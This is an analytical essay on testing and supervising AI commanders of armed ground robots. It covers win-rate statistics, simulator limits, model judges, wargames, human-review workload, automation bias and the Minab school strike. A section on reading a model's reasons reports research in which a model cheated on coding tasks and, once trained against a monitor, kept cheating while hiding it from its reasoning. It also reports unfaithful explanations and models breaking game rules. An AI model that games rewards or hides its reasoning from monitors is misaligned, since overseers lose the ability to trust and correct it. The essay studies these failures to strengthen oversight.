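A win rate is an average over the fights in a test, so the 83% that Wang and colleagues report estimates how often their commander would win in the same arena, under the same rules, against the same rule-based opponent. Anyone who applies the figure to a real depot has to argue that the differences between the depot and the simulation don't matter.

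The mix of fights can change the win rate even if the commander stays the same. Suppose a commander wins 90% of its fights on open ground and 50% in towns. If nine out of ten test fights are on open ground and the rest are in towns, its win rate is 86%. If an army then uses the commander in towns 70% of the time and on open ground otherwise, its win rate will be 62%.

The meaning of a simulated victory also depends on how a win is defined. Wang and colleagues don't say who wins a fight that reaches the 200-second limit. A lieutenant holding a road for a convoy would count the fight as a victory if the convoy got through, even if every red robot was still working.

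### How many fights are behind the 83%

Wang and colleagues ran "ten independent experiments" for each pairing and averaged the results. Each experiment was probably a batch of fights, because ten single fights could not produce win rates such as 83%, 67% and 58%. They would produce only multiples of 10%, or of 5% if a draw counted as half a win. The paper doesn't give the batch size.

Suppose there were only ten fights and the commander won eight. A Wilson interval gives the range of true win rates that are compatible with such a result. For an observed rate *p* in *n* fights, its two ends are

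(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Eight wins in ten give a range of 49% to 94%, so the commander could be an even match for its opponent or almost unbeatable. If each experiment was a batch of ten fights, making 100 in all, 83 wins would give a range of 74% to 89%.

Comparing two commanders takes more fights than measuring one. Against the rule-based opponent, the full system won 83% of its fights and the single trained vision-language model won 67%. Each commander needs about 114 fights for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Against the RL opponent, the rates were 80% and 71%, and detecting that smaller difference takes about 360 fights each. With 100 fights each, two equally good commanders would differ by at least 16 points about once in 100 tests, and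 by at least 9 points about once in seven.

Even 100 fights may carry less information than 100 independent fights would. If all the fights in a batch start from the same positions, and those positions favour one side, the fights will tend to end the same way. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of fights by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of fights in a batch and *r* is the correlation between their results. With ten fights in a batch and a correlation of 0.3, 100 fights carry as much information as about 27 independent ones.

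Two of the pairings give a rough idea of the noise, because blue and red had equal forces and followed the same policy, so blue should win at most half the fights. It won 58% when both sides used the rules and 56% when both used the RL policy. Luck could explain both results, because in 100 fights between equal teams, blue's wins would differ from 50 by at least 8 about 13% of the time. The full system's 8-point lead over fixed rules against the RL opponent is therefore weak evidence that the system was better.

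The survival rates suggest that something besides luck may have helped blue. With the RL policy on both sides, blue's survival rate was 0.67, or two surviving blue robots for every red one.

A hidden advantage for blue would matter less when comparing two blue commanders, since both would have it. The best evidence in the paper is therefore that the full system's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than that of the rules against themselves, and 24 points higher than that of the RL policy against itself. Between 50 and 60 independent fights per commander would usually be enough to detect differences that large. Researchers could make such comparisons more precise, without running more fights, by starting both commanders from the same positions.

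### Failures too rare to appear

A commander that wins most of its fights may still do something disastrous once in a thousand fights. The 3/*n* limit on unlawful attacks, which statisticians call the rule of three, applies to any failure that never appears in *n* independent trials. If the chance of a failure is *p* per fight, the chance of seeing none in *n* fights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

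Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials if none fail, about 4,700 if one fails, and about 6,300 if two fail. This is practical in simulation, where 3,000 fights of 200 seconds each add up to about a week of simulated time. A field exercise that managed ten fights a day would need 300 days to complete 3,000.

Suppose Wang and colleagues ran 100 fights per pairing and never saw the commander order an attack on one of its own robots. The true rate of such orders could still be as high as 3% of fights. At that rate, an army with 200 robot teams that each fought five times would see such orders in about 30 fights. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 fights, it would see them in about one.

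The rule also assumes that the trials resemble future fights. If a commander fails only in smoke, 3,000 clear-weather trials without a failure provide no evidence about that risk.

### What the simulation leaves out

Wang and colleagues' simulation omits several conditions of real combat, and each omission weakens a different claim.

| Missing from the simulation | Claim that the omission weakens |
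|---|---|
| Hidden enemies (the camera covers the whole arena) | The commander knows enough about the battlefield to plan |
| Rain, smoke and darkness | It describes about three quarters of the scene correctly |
| Broken cameras and unreliable radios | Its orders use a current picture and reach the robots |
| Civilians and people who are wounded or surrendering | An order that wins the fight is acceptable |
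| Unequal forces | It can fight when outnumbered and knows when to avoid a fight |
| Opponents that learn from their losses | It will keep winning after the first few fights |

The pair of models and the single model both had a perfect view of the arena, so the finding that the pair did better could also hold on a real battlefield, even if both win rates fell. But a condition missing from the simulation can affect two designs differently. A broken camera, for example, might hurt the pair's performance more because its second model never sees the image.

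In some respects, the simulation may be harder for the commander than a real fight. Its robots must come within a metre of each other, so a picture that is 15 seconds old is nearly useless. The same delay might matter much less in a fight at 300 yards between robots that mostly stay behind cover. The 83% could therefore be too high or too low for a given real fight, though most of what the simulation leaves out would make the commander's job harder.

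Scores for parts of the system don't fill these gaps. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not match its performance in operations. In Wang and colleagues' larger fights, for example, the commander's perception scores held steady while its robots' survival rate fell sharply.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

The commander was trained and tested in the same simulator. The same software generated the maps, one hit always eliminated a robot, and both teams used the same motion controller and path-planning program. The model could therefore learn how red robots turn and accelerate by watching its own. It could also learn that a hit never fails, and so send one robot where two would be wiser if guns sometimes missed. A high score in this simulator cannot show how much of what the model learned was tactics and how much was specific to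 this program.

Starting each fight from new random positions prevents the model from relying on memory of a previous fight, but it doesn't change those habits. Wang and colleagues also list survival rate, one of their reported measures, as a target for fine-tuning. If they adjusted the models until the survival rate against these two opponents was high, the final scores partly reflect that adjustment.

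The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of military AI, separates four kinds of data to avoid this problem. Developers train a model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, from the developers. It shares no examples with the others and must include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. Wang and colleagues' tests with five robots a side resemble the third kind. Their tests with seven and nine a side were slightly closer to the fourth, and the commander's advantage shrank in them.

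A second laboratory could improve the test inexpensively by building its own simulator from a written description of the fight, with different graphics, a different motion controller and guns that sometimes miss. A commander that had learned general tactics should lose little of its advantage in the new simulator.

### Models as referees

A simulator uses fixed rules to decide who wins, but written plans need a judge, and researchers increasingly use language models for that job. *WARBENCH*'s three judges were all models that were also under test. Barkley and colleagues avoided that overlap by having GPT-4o grade the reasoning of Qwen and Gemma models. GPT-4o gave the Qwen models near-perfect grades, but those grades reflect only its assessment of their explanations.

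Judging one's own work is a known source of bias. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which models preferred their own text, especially if they were better at recognising it. In a panel of three, a judge that gave its own plans an extra 0.09 would raise their average score by 0.03, which is the whole gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro on open ground in *WARBENCH*. This bias could not explain why the small models did so much worse, so the benchmark's broad finding is more reliable than its ranking of the leading models.

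Epstein argues that researchers pay too much attention to which model does the judging and too little to the procedure it follows. Wargamers have worked on judging procedures for two centuries. The Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of the 1820s settled each clash with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow, but this introduced its own biases.

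To measure the effect of the procedure, Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise about a cyberattack by AI agents. A player states the odds that an action will succeed, the referee turns the odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the referee set a different target. The rulebook set the target under rigid refereeing, a model could adjust the rulebook's number under semi-rigid refereeing, and the model chose the number itself under free refereeing. The fourth option was a panel of four models, each ruling freely.

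When Epstein ran the same judge twice, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed under semi-rigid refereeing and 14% to 16% under free refereeing. Less variation is expected under semi-rigid refereeing because the judge has a number to start from. Swapping Claude Opus 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same judge, a gap too small to confirm with nine games.

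The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. The exercise's published conclusions were less stable than this total. One rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed in every repeat run. Epstein also recorded how much the four panel members disagreed, hoping this would identify doubtful rulings, but it did not.

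Epstein considers the usual set-up, in which a model uses a marking scheme to pick a score, closest to free refereeing. Suppose a judge passes or fails 136 plans and 15% of its verdicts change at random on a second run. About 20 verdicts change, but most of the changes cancel out, so the overall pass rate typically moves by about 3 percentage points. In a group of 20 plans, such as those for one type of terrain, the pass rate typically moves by about 9 points. Noise in the judge's verdicts can therefore affect the breakdowns that interest a commander much more than the benchmark average.

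Epstein recommends choosing the refereeing method before the model, publishing how often the judge rules differently on the same case, and counting the rulings behind each conclusion. A test of tactical plans could follow this by using a program for whatever can be calculated, such as whether a hospital lies within range of a planned shot. The judge would adjust a starting score for the rest and give a written reason. A judge can be consistent but always wrong, and Epstein's experiment didn't measure which rulings were correct. It also didn't involve grading other models' work, so the recommendations still need to be tested on a benchmark like *WARBENCH*.

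### The argument over AI in wargames

Wargames fall between a small arena and a field exercise, and armed forces want models to play in them. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever work in matrix games, in which players argue for what their actions would achieve. Cohen writes that professional games study how people reach decisions, and that the result matters less. A model doesn't hold grudges against other players or forget things as people do. It may also break the rules to reach its goal, and Cohen does not trust it to keep a secret.

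These objections are weaker when the blue player is the machine commander an army plans to use. It doesn't need to behave like a person, and testers would want to discover any tendency to break rules. Cohen's case is much stronger for the red side. If a language model plays a human enemy commander, blue may learn to beat opponents who never panic or lose track of a platoon, and its win rate against people could be quite different.

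League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players can turn wargames into proper experiments. A game with people is expensive, so organisers rarely repeat it enough to separate a real effect from luck, and they can't hold the players' moods and backgrounds constant. With models, organisers can change one condition and replay the game many times.

In League and Dawson's games, two nuclear-armed states, both played by models, got through a border crisis without war. Giving one of them new tactical nuclear weapons did not change that. When League and Dawson instead gave that state an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. An earlier study by Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. League and Dawson propose that much of the aggression comes from the game's objectives rather than from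 the models themselves, but they ran each version only a few times and say that this cannot settle the matter.

In tactical tests, a commander may also look aggressive or cautious in Wang and colleagues' arena because it has only one objective there, so testers should vary the objective as well as the map.

The US Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, the service's head of studies and analysis, sees AI as particularly useful for imitating individual commanders. Niewood also said that the fog of war, even on the American side, "is not something we really know how to incorporate". This is a serious gap for testing a machine commander, because uncertainty about the enemy is one of the main things Wang and colleagues left out.

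Games between people and machines avoid the problem of an unrealistic red player. The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament began on 1 December 2026 and will run until April 2027. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, officials and contractors will play online against an AI from the company Strategy Robot, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The organisers say the AI uses game theory and adapts its plans rather than following a script. A language model will help the human players review their games.

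The tournament will provide little evidence about vision-language models, because the Marine Corps does not describe the AI opponent as one and there is no sign that it has to interpret camera images. The same format would still be a good way to test one. The most useful result would be how the AI's win rate changes as the players learn. If it won 80% of games in December and 50% in March, the March figure would better indicate how it would perform in a long war. The researchers would have to account for weaker players dropping out, which could also lower the AI's win rate.

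### A sequence of harder tests

Testers can evaluate a system in several stages, using each stage to check predictions from the one before, because no single test can be both realistic and practical to repeat thousands of times.

The first stage is simulation with much more variety. Suppose testers use three kinds of weather, three force ratios, three levels of sensor failure, scenes with and without civilians, and four opponents. That makes 216 combinations, and 114 fights in each would total about 25,000. The Department of Defense's manual suggests combinatorial testing, which looks for failures caused by conditions acting together. If testers only need every pair of conditions to occur at least once, 12 combinations are enough, and they can then run most of their fights in the combinations that caused problems. They should report the result for each condition, because an average can hide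 the fact that a commander always fails in smoke.

The next step is to test against opponents that adapt, since a program that beats every fixed opponent can still lose to one trained against it. Testers could give a team of attackers a fixed number of practice fights against the commander and publish the commander's win rate after 10, 100 and 10,000 of them. The manual calls for this general kind of test, including attempts to deceive the model and corrupt its data.

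The third stage, hardware in the loop, connects the robots' real computers, radios and perhaps cameras to a simulated battlefield. The simulation must run in real time, so the battle continues while a commander takes 15 seconds to respond. The test also uses the compressed model that will go into the vehicle. The manual requires testers to consider how compression might affect a model, which is sensible given how much compression harmed the small models in *WARBENCH*. It also recommends mixing real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces, which lets testers explore dangerous failures without putting soldiers at risk.

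In the last stage, real robots fight an opposing force of soldiers who play the enemy and try to win. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, says that realistic conditions routinely expose new weaknesses, and that testers need live data to check their simulations. In a recent war game described in Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment 'decimates' 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team*, a Ukrainian drone regiment destroyed so many vehicles that the organisers had to keep returning them to play. The game exposed shortcomings in how the Americans responded to drones.

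Field tests will always be few, but even a few can discredit a simulation. Suppose the earlier stages predict that a commander will win 80% of its fights against an opposing force. If that is right, the commander has only about a 3% chance of winning 12 or fewer of 20 fights. An army that saw this result would have good reason to distrust the simulation, even though 20 fights are far too few to measure the true win rate closely or to find rare failures.

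Large exercises already bring together much of what such a test would need. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* describes Project Convergence-Capstone 6, held in California in July 2026, where troops from five countries tried autonomous vehicles, AI-enabled command systems and electronic warfare equipment. But an event with more than 90 technologies is better for showing whether equipment works together than for measuring one system. A proper test of a model commander would repeat the same mission several times, some with the model in command and some with a lieutenant, against an opposing force that didn't know which it was facing.

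### Who would run the tests

The main American manual for operational testing does not cover vision-language models as commanders. The version issued in December 2024 explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes vision-language models, until test methods for them mature. The Department of Defense published two guidebooks in 2025 for the earlier tests that developers run while building a system: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) in February and one on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) in September.

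Meanwhile DOT&E, the office that oversees operational tests, has shrunk. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its staff and any functions not required by law. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, DOT&E's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. In the land warfare section, which would naturally cover armed ground robots, they fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

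The Pentagon says the cuts save money, and GAO found that they streamlined some processes. But staff told GAO's auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route. That route is outside DOT&E's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

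Outsiders can also see less of the results. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website, and that two members of Congress wrote to object in August. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April.

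As of March 2026, Pentagon officials planned to revise their weapons testing policies by the end of the year. GAO had recommended that the new policies make more use of digital twins, detailed computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system. Digital twins could make repeated tests of a ground robot much cheaper, but testers would still need field trials to check whether the twin fails in the same situations as the robot.

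## What human oversight requires and where it fails

Even a well-tested AI commander will sometimes give a bad order, and the usual safeguard is to have a person supervise it. How much that helps depends on what the person can see, how long they have to think, and what the robots do when they lose contact. It also depends on the kind of supervision, because a lieutenant who has to approve an attack needs to know far more than one who only has a stop button.

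### Approving, vetoing, setting limits and stopping

The lieutenant at the depot could oversee the model in four ways, or combine several of them.

| Form of oversight | What the lieutenant must know | Time it takes | If the radio link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each order | What the order will do and who is near the target | Seconds to minutes per order | The robots get no new orders |
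| Vetoing orders | The same, in time to object | The same, within a fixed window | Orders go ahead unless the design prevents it |
| Setting limits in advance | What could happen anywhere inside the limits | Minutes or hours before the fight | The limits still apply if the robots carry them |
| Stopping the system | That something is going wrong | A moment to press the button, longer to notice | The signal to stop does not arrive |

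Approval and veto systems can use the same screen, but they differ in what happens when the lieutenant doesn't respond. If the lieutenant is distracted, Blue 3 and Blue 4 wait behind the warehouse under an approval system and may lose the fight, while under a veto system they go into the yard. A designer could make the veto system wait for proof that the lieutenant has received each order, but then jamming would stop the robots, as it does under approval.

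Humans can set limits in advance on where and for how long the robots operate, what they may attack and what they may do. The lieutenant might allow attacks only on armed robots, only in the yard and only for the next minute. An ordinary program can enforce the area and time limits with a position sensor and a clock, without relying on the model. A limit on target types is less dependable, because a rule against firing at people does not protect a family that the model misidentifies as a robot.

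The longer a permission lasts, the more the situation can change before it ends. Suppose the lieutenant checks that nobody is within 100 metres of the yard and allows firing for one minute. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 84 metres in that time and is still outside the yard. With a two-minute permission, the same person could reach the yard with more than 45 seconds left. A car at 10 metres per second could reach it in 10 seconds, so the lieutenant would need to check a much larger area or give a much shorter permission.

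A stop button, which seems the simplest form of oversight, depends on someone noticing the problem first. If that takes 5 seconds and the signal takes another second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 12 metres in that time, and any shots it fires can't be undone. Designers also have to decide what the robot should do when the button is pressed. It may be lost if it halts in the open, but if it keeps defending itself, it is still deciding whom to shoot.

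Designers can make the stop button work without a radio link by having each robot stop unless it keeps receiving a signal. An opponent can then halt the whole team with a jammer. In a less drastic version, robots that lose the signal lose only their permission to attack and can still drive to cover.

### Three seconds per order

If a commander sends orders to five robots every 15 seconds, about the pace of Wang and colleagues' system, a single reviewer has 3 seconds per order. A reviewer who reads four words a second can read 12 words in that time, roughly the length of the order itself.

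A reviewer who needs 20 seconds to read an order, find the robot on the map and look for people near the target can check 3 of the 20 orders the model issues each minute. In a 200-second fight, the model would issue about 65 orders and the reviewer would check 10. If every order needed approval, most of the other 55 would never go out or would arrive too late to be useful. If orders went ahead unless the reviewer vetoed them, those 55 would go ahead unread. Even if the reviewer recognised every bad order they read, choosing orders at random would catch only about 15% of the bad ones.

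*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) repeats reports that officers using Israel's Lavender system early in the Gaza war had only 20 seconds to decide whether to engage each target. That may be enough time to confirm that an order refers to an armed robot, but it is hardly enough to find out who is behind a wall.

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems. For five robots, checking twenty orders a minute takes 400 seconds of work, enough to occupy seven people without a pause. Reviewers also need some idle time. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, and the results suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the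 time. Keeping reviewers at that limit would require ten of them at the depot.

Each order would still wait 20 seconds for its check, and the picture it was based on would be about 35 seconds old when the robots received the order. In that time, a robot at top speed could travel 70 metres. Reviewers who each see only one order can also break a plan that depends on several. If one approves Blue 3's advance while another rejects Blue 1's covering fire, Blue 3 goes into the yard without support.

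### Approving less often

The lieutenant can reduce the load by checking something other than individual orders. The table assumes that a quarter of orders are attacks, that a plan lasts two minutes and takes one minute to check, and that one order in ten falls outside the preset limits. The number of people is set so that each is busy at most 70% of the time.

| What the lieutenant checks | Checking per minute of fighting | People needed | What nobody checks |
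|---|---|---|---|
| Every order | 400 seconds | 10 | Nothing |
| Attack orders only | 100 seconds | 3 | Moves that may lead to a fight |
| Each new plan | 30 seconds | 1 | The 40 orders that carry out each plan |
| Orders outside preset limits | 40 seconds | 1 | Every order inside the limits |
| Preset limits, before the fight | None | 0 | Every order |

The robots under Wang and colleagues' commander automatically engage any opponent within reach, so an order to drive can also lead to an attack. Checking only attack orders would not work unless the designers first separated permission to fire from orders to drive.

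Approving a plan makes the workload manageable for one person, but the lieutenant no longer decides what the units do once they meet the enemy. The lieutenant may have agreed to send Blue 3 and Blue 4 through the yard to attack the red robots on the road, but has not agreed to the shot Blue 3 takes if one of those robots turns back and stops beside the occupied warehouse.

An approved target can also change before the attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At 5 metres per second, each tank could be 6 kilometres away, in an area full of other vehicles that the officer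 who approved the attack never considered.

The plan could require new approval whenever someone unexpected appears or a target leaves the area. But if the same model processes the map and triggers approval requests, a family it fails to detect will not trigger one. A separate detector would be a better trigger because it might not miss the same things.

Referring only the exceptions to the lieutenant has a different weakness, because exceptions tend to come together. Two a minute would keep one person busy 67% of the time on average, but if a family walks out of the warehouse, all five orders may fall outside the limits at once. The last would wait 100 seconds for a decision, during which the model would produce six more sets of orders. The robots therefore need something safe to do while they wait.

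*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) goes further and proposes treating AI agents as subordinates. Their commander would give them a clear intent (which Colonel Bell insisted on writing himself), test them on real missions, observe how they perform when cut off, and take responsibility for the risk. Nichols already runs agents this way, but only for a hobby project that searches for underpriced computer hardware, where a misunderstood intent would at worst lose money.

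Nichols also cites tests by the evaluation group METR in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task rated at 30 hours of human work in all six attempts, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. An officer who has seen a sergeant handle a difficult assault can usually trust that sergeant with a simple patrol. That inference is unsafe with a model, so its commander would have to test it on easy tasks too.

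### Agreeing with the machine

These calculations assume that a reviewer who checks a bad order will reject it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that doubtful.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people defer to AI advice in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures labeled as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its label, identified it as enemy or civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision more than half the time in one experiment and about two thirds of the time in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

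The participants were not soldiers, and the pictures went by so fast that many must have been unsure of their first answer. Relying on a second opinion is reasonable in that position if the adviser might have seen more. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the common remedy of making people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's, because these participants did so and still gave way most of the time.

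How much people know about AI seems to affect whether they rely on it too much, but the relationship isn't linear. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make a lieutenant more likely to trust AI too much.

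Trained experts may resist bad advice better. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) tested 28 pathologists, who abandoned correct first judgements after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not increase this rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Pathologists work with clear, familiar images, so the rate would probably be higher for an officer whose view is obscured by smoke.

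Military crews have trusted automation with fatal results. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Problems with the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft also contributed to the shootdowns.

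Trusting the machine would be especially harmful where it is less accurate than the person checking it. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Confidence scores might not help analysts catch such errors. The same article describes an experimental US Air Force system that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%.

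Reviewers also get little practice at rejecting orders when bad ones are rare. If one order in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who checks three a minute will see a bad one about every 33 minutes of fighting, or once in ten fights like those in the arena. Airport screeners have the same problem, so some airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray display. An army could insert bad orders into exercises and count how many each officer catches. It would take about 100 such orders to measure the catch rate to within 10 percentage points.

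### Reading the model's reasons

A language model's stated reasons for an order help the supervising lieutenant only if they reflect what caused the decision. Advocates of language models as commanders point out that the lieutenant can read these reasons, but the reasons can be inaccurate. For example, a model might explain an order to attack by saying that the enemy robot is isolated, when it has learned to attack whatever is nearest.

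In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how often models' explanations leave out something that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, an honest account of the reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lieutenant shouldn't take a detailed explanation as a sign of honesty.

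Some other tests give more favorable results. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. A model that answers yes to both and justifies each answer has invented at least one of the justifications. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in this way on 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly always consistent on this test even though it did not mention three quarters of its hints in the earlier one, so a single figure for a model's honesty means little. All these models are well over a year old.

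Written reasons can be valuable even when they are incomplete. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A monitoring model that read its reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers trained the first model to avoid reasoning that the monitor objected to, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it. An army that rewarded its AI commander for acceptable explanations could get the same result.

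A model's written reasoning is probably most informative when the model needs to write it down to solve the problem. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of reasoning from reasoning that justifies an answer afterwards. A model might need written steps to coordinate five robots through a yard, but it does not need them to order an attack on the nearest visible robot, so the reason it gives for that order could have played no part in the decision.

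Wang and colleagues' commander may have learned from its worked examples to reason before giving an order, or only to write text that resembles reasoning, and it is hard to tell which. Engineers could test this by changing the fact cited in its explanation. If Blue 3 attacks "because the red robot is alone", they could add a second red robot to the description and ask again. An unchanged order would suggest that the stated reason wasn't the real one, though there might have been several reasons, each sufficient for the order.

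A model's written reasons can still contain a useful warning. Gemma3-12B recommended one target in its written reasons but sent the drone to another, and in a separate case models mentioned the misleading notes that had redirected a robot arm. Such warnings help only if a person or an automated monitor reads them before the robot moves.

In a short fight, a person could rarely read the model's explanations in time to check its orders. Five explanations of 60 words each take 75 seconds to read, and new ones would arrive every 15 seconds. A second model could read them in time, but it would add some delay and might share the first model's weaknesses. The explanations also depend on the model's description of the scene. If that description leaves out a family, an order can be wrong even when the explanation is convincing and accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

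### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them under 12. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, estimates that 120 children were killed. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

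Humans, not a model, commanded the attack and decided what to hit. US forces used the Maven Smart System for decision support. This Palantir software combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, reportedly ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Maven provided this support at great speed, as US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

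Press reports citing officials mostly describe a record-keeping failure. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the imagery was reportedly seven years old. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports citing US officials also blame ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

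Palantir disputes that its software was at fault, saying there is no evidence for this, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so it was not publicly known whether Maven or Claude had proposed the school as a target, who had reviewed it, or how long the review took. US procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand, but The Decoder reports that it was unclear whether anyone had started vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first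 day of a campaign.

High tempo by itself need not have prevented a proper check. Verifying a thousand targets in a day, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people on duty around the clock. That is a modest number for a campaign of this size, and the building had been on file for years before the war. Speed probably mattered more because it discouraged a second look on the day. There were also fewer people available to check. Air Force Times reports that in early 2026 the defence secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90%, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

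Checking the same record again might not have helped, because it would still have listed the site as a naval facility. The reviewer needed information from other sources, such as the school's website and its active social media presence. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing records with public services such as Google Maps and having a person examine any conflict. This use of AI would strengthen human oversight by directing reviewers to the few records most likely to be wrong.

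The lieutenant at the depot would face the same problem, but with a few seconds instead of several years. Checking an order against the model's description would show only that the order matches the description. To find a family that the model had missed, the lieutenant would need the camera picture and time to look at it.

### What governments require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", in the 2012 wording quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Robots that attack on a model's orders seem to fit this definition. The model that writes those orders is harder to classify, and Tan finds it unclear where the policy places AI agents that plan and carry out operations.

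The directive's main requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not explain what level is appropriate or who decides. Tan notes that the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is sensible up to a point, since a ship defending itself against missiles needs less human involvement per shot than a patrol in a town. But a lieutenant who approves every shot and one who sets an area and then stops supervising could both claim to meet the standard.

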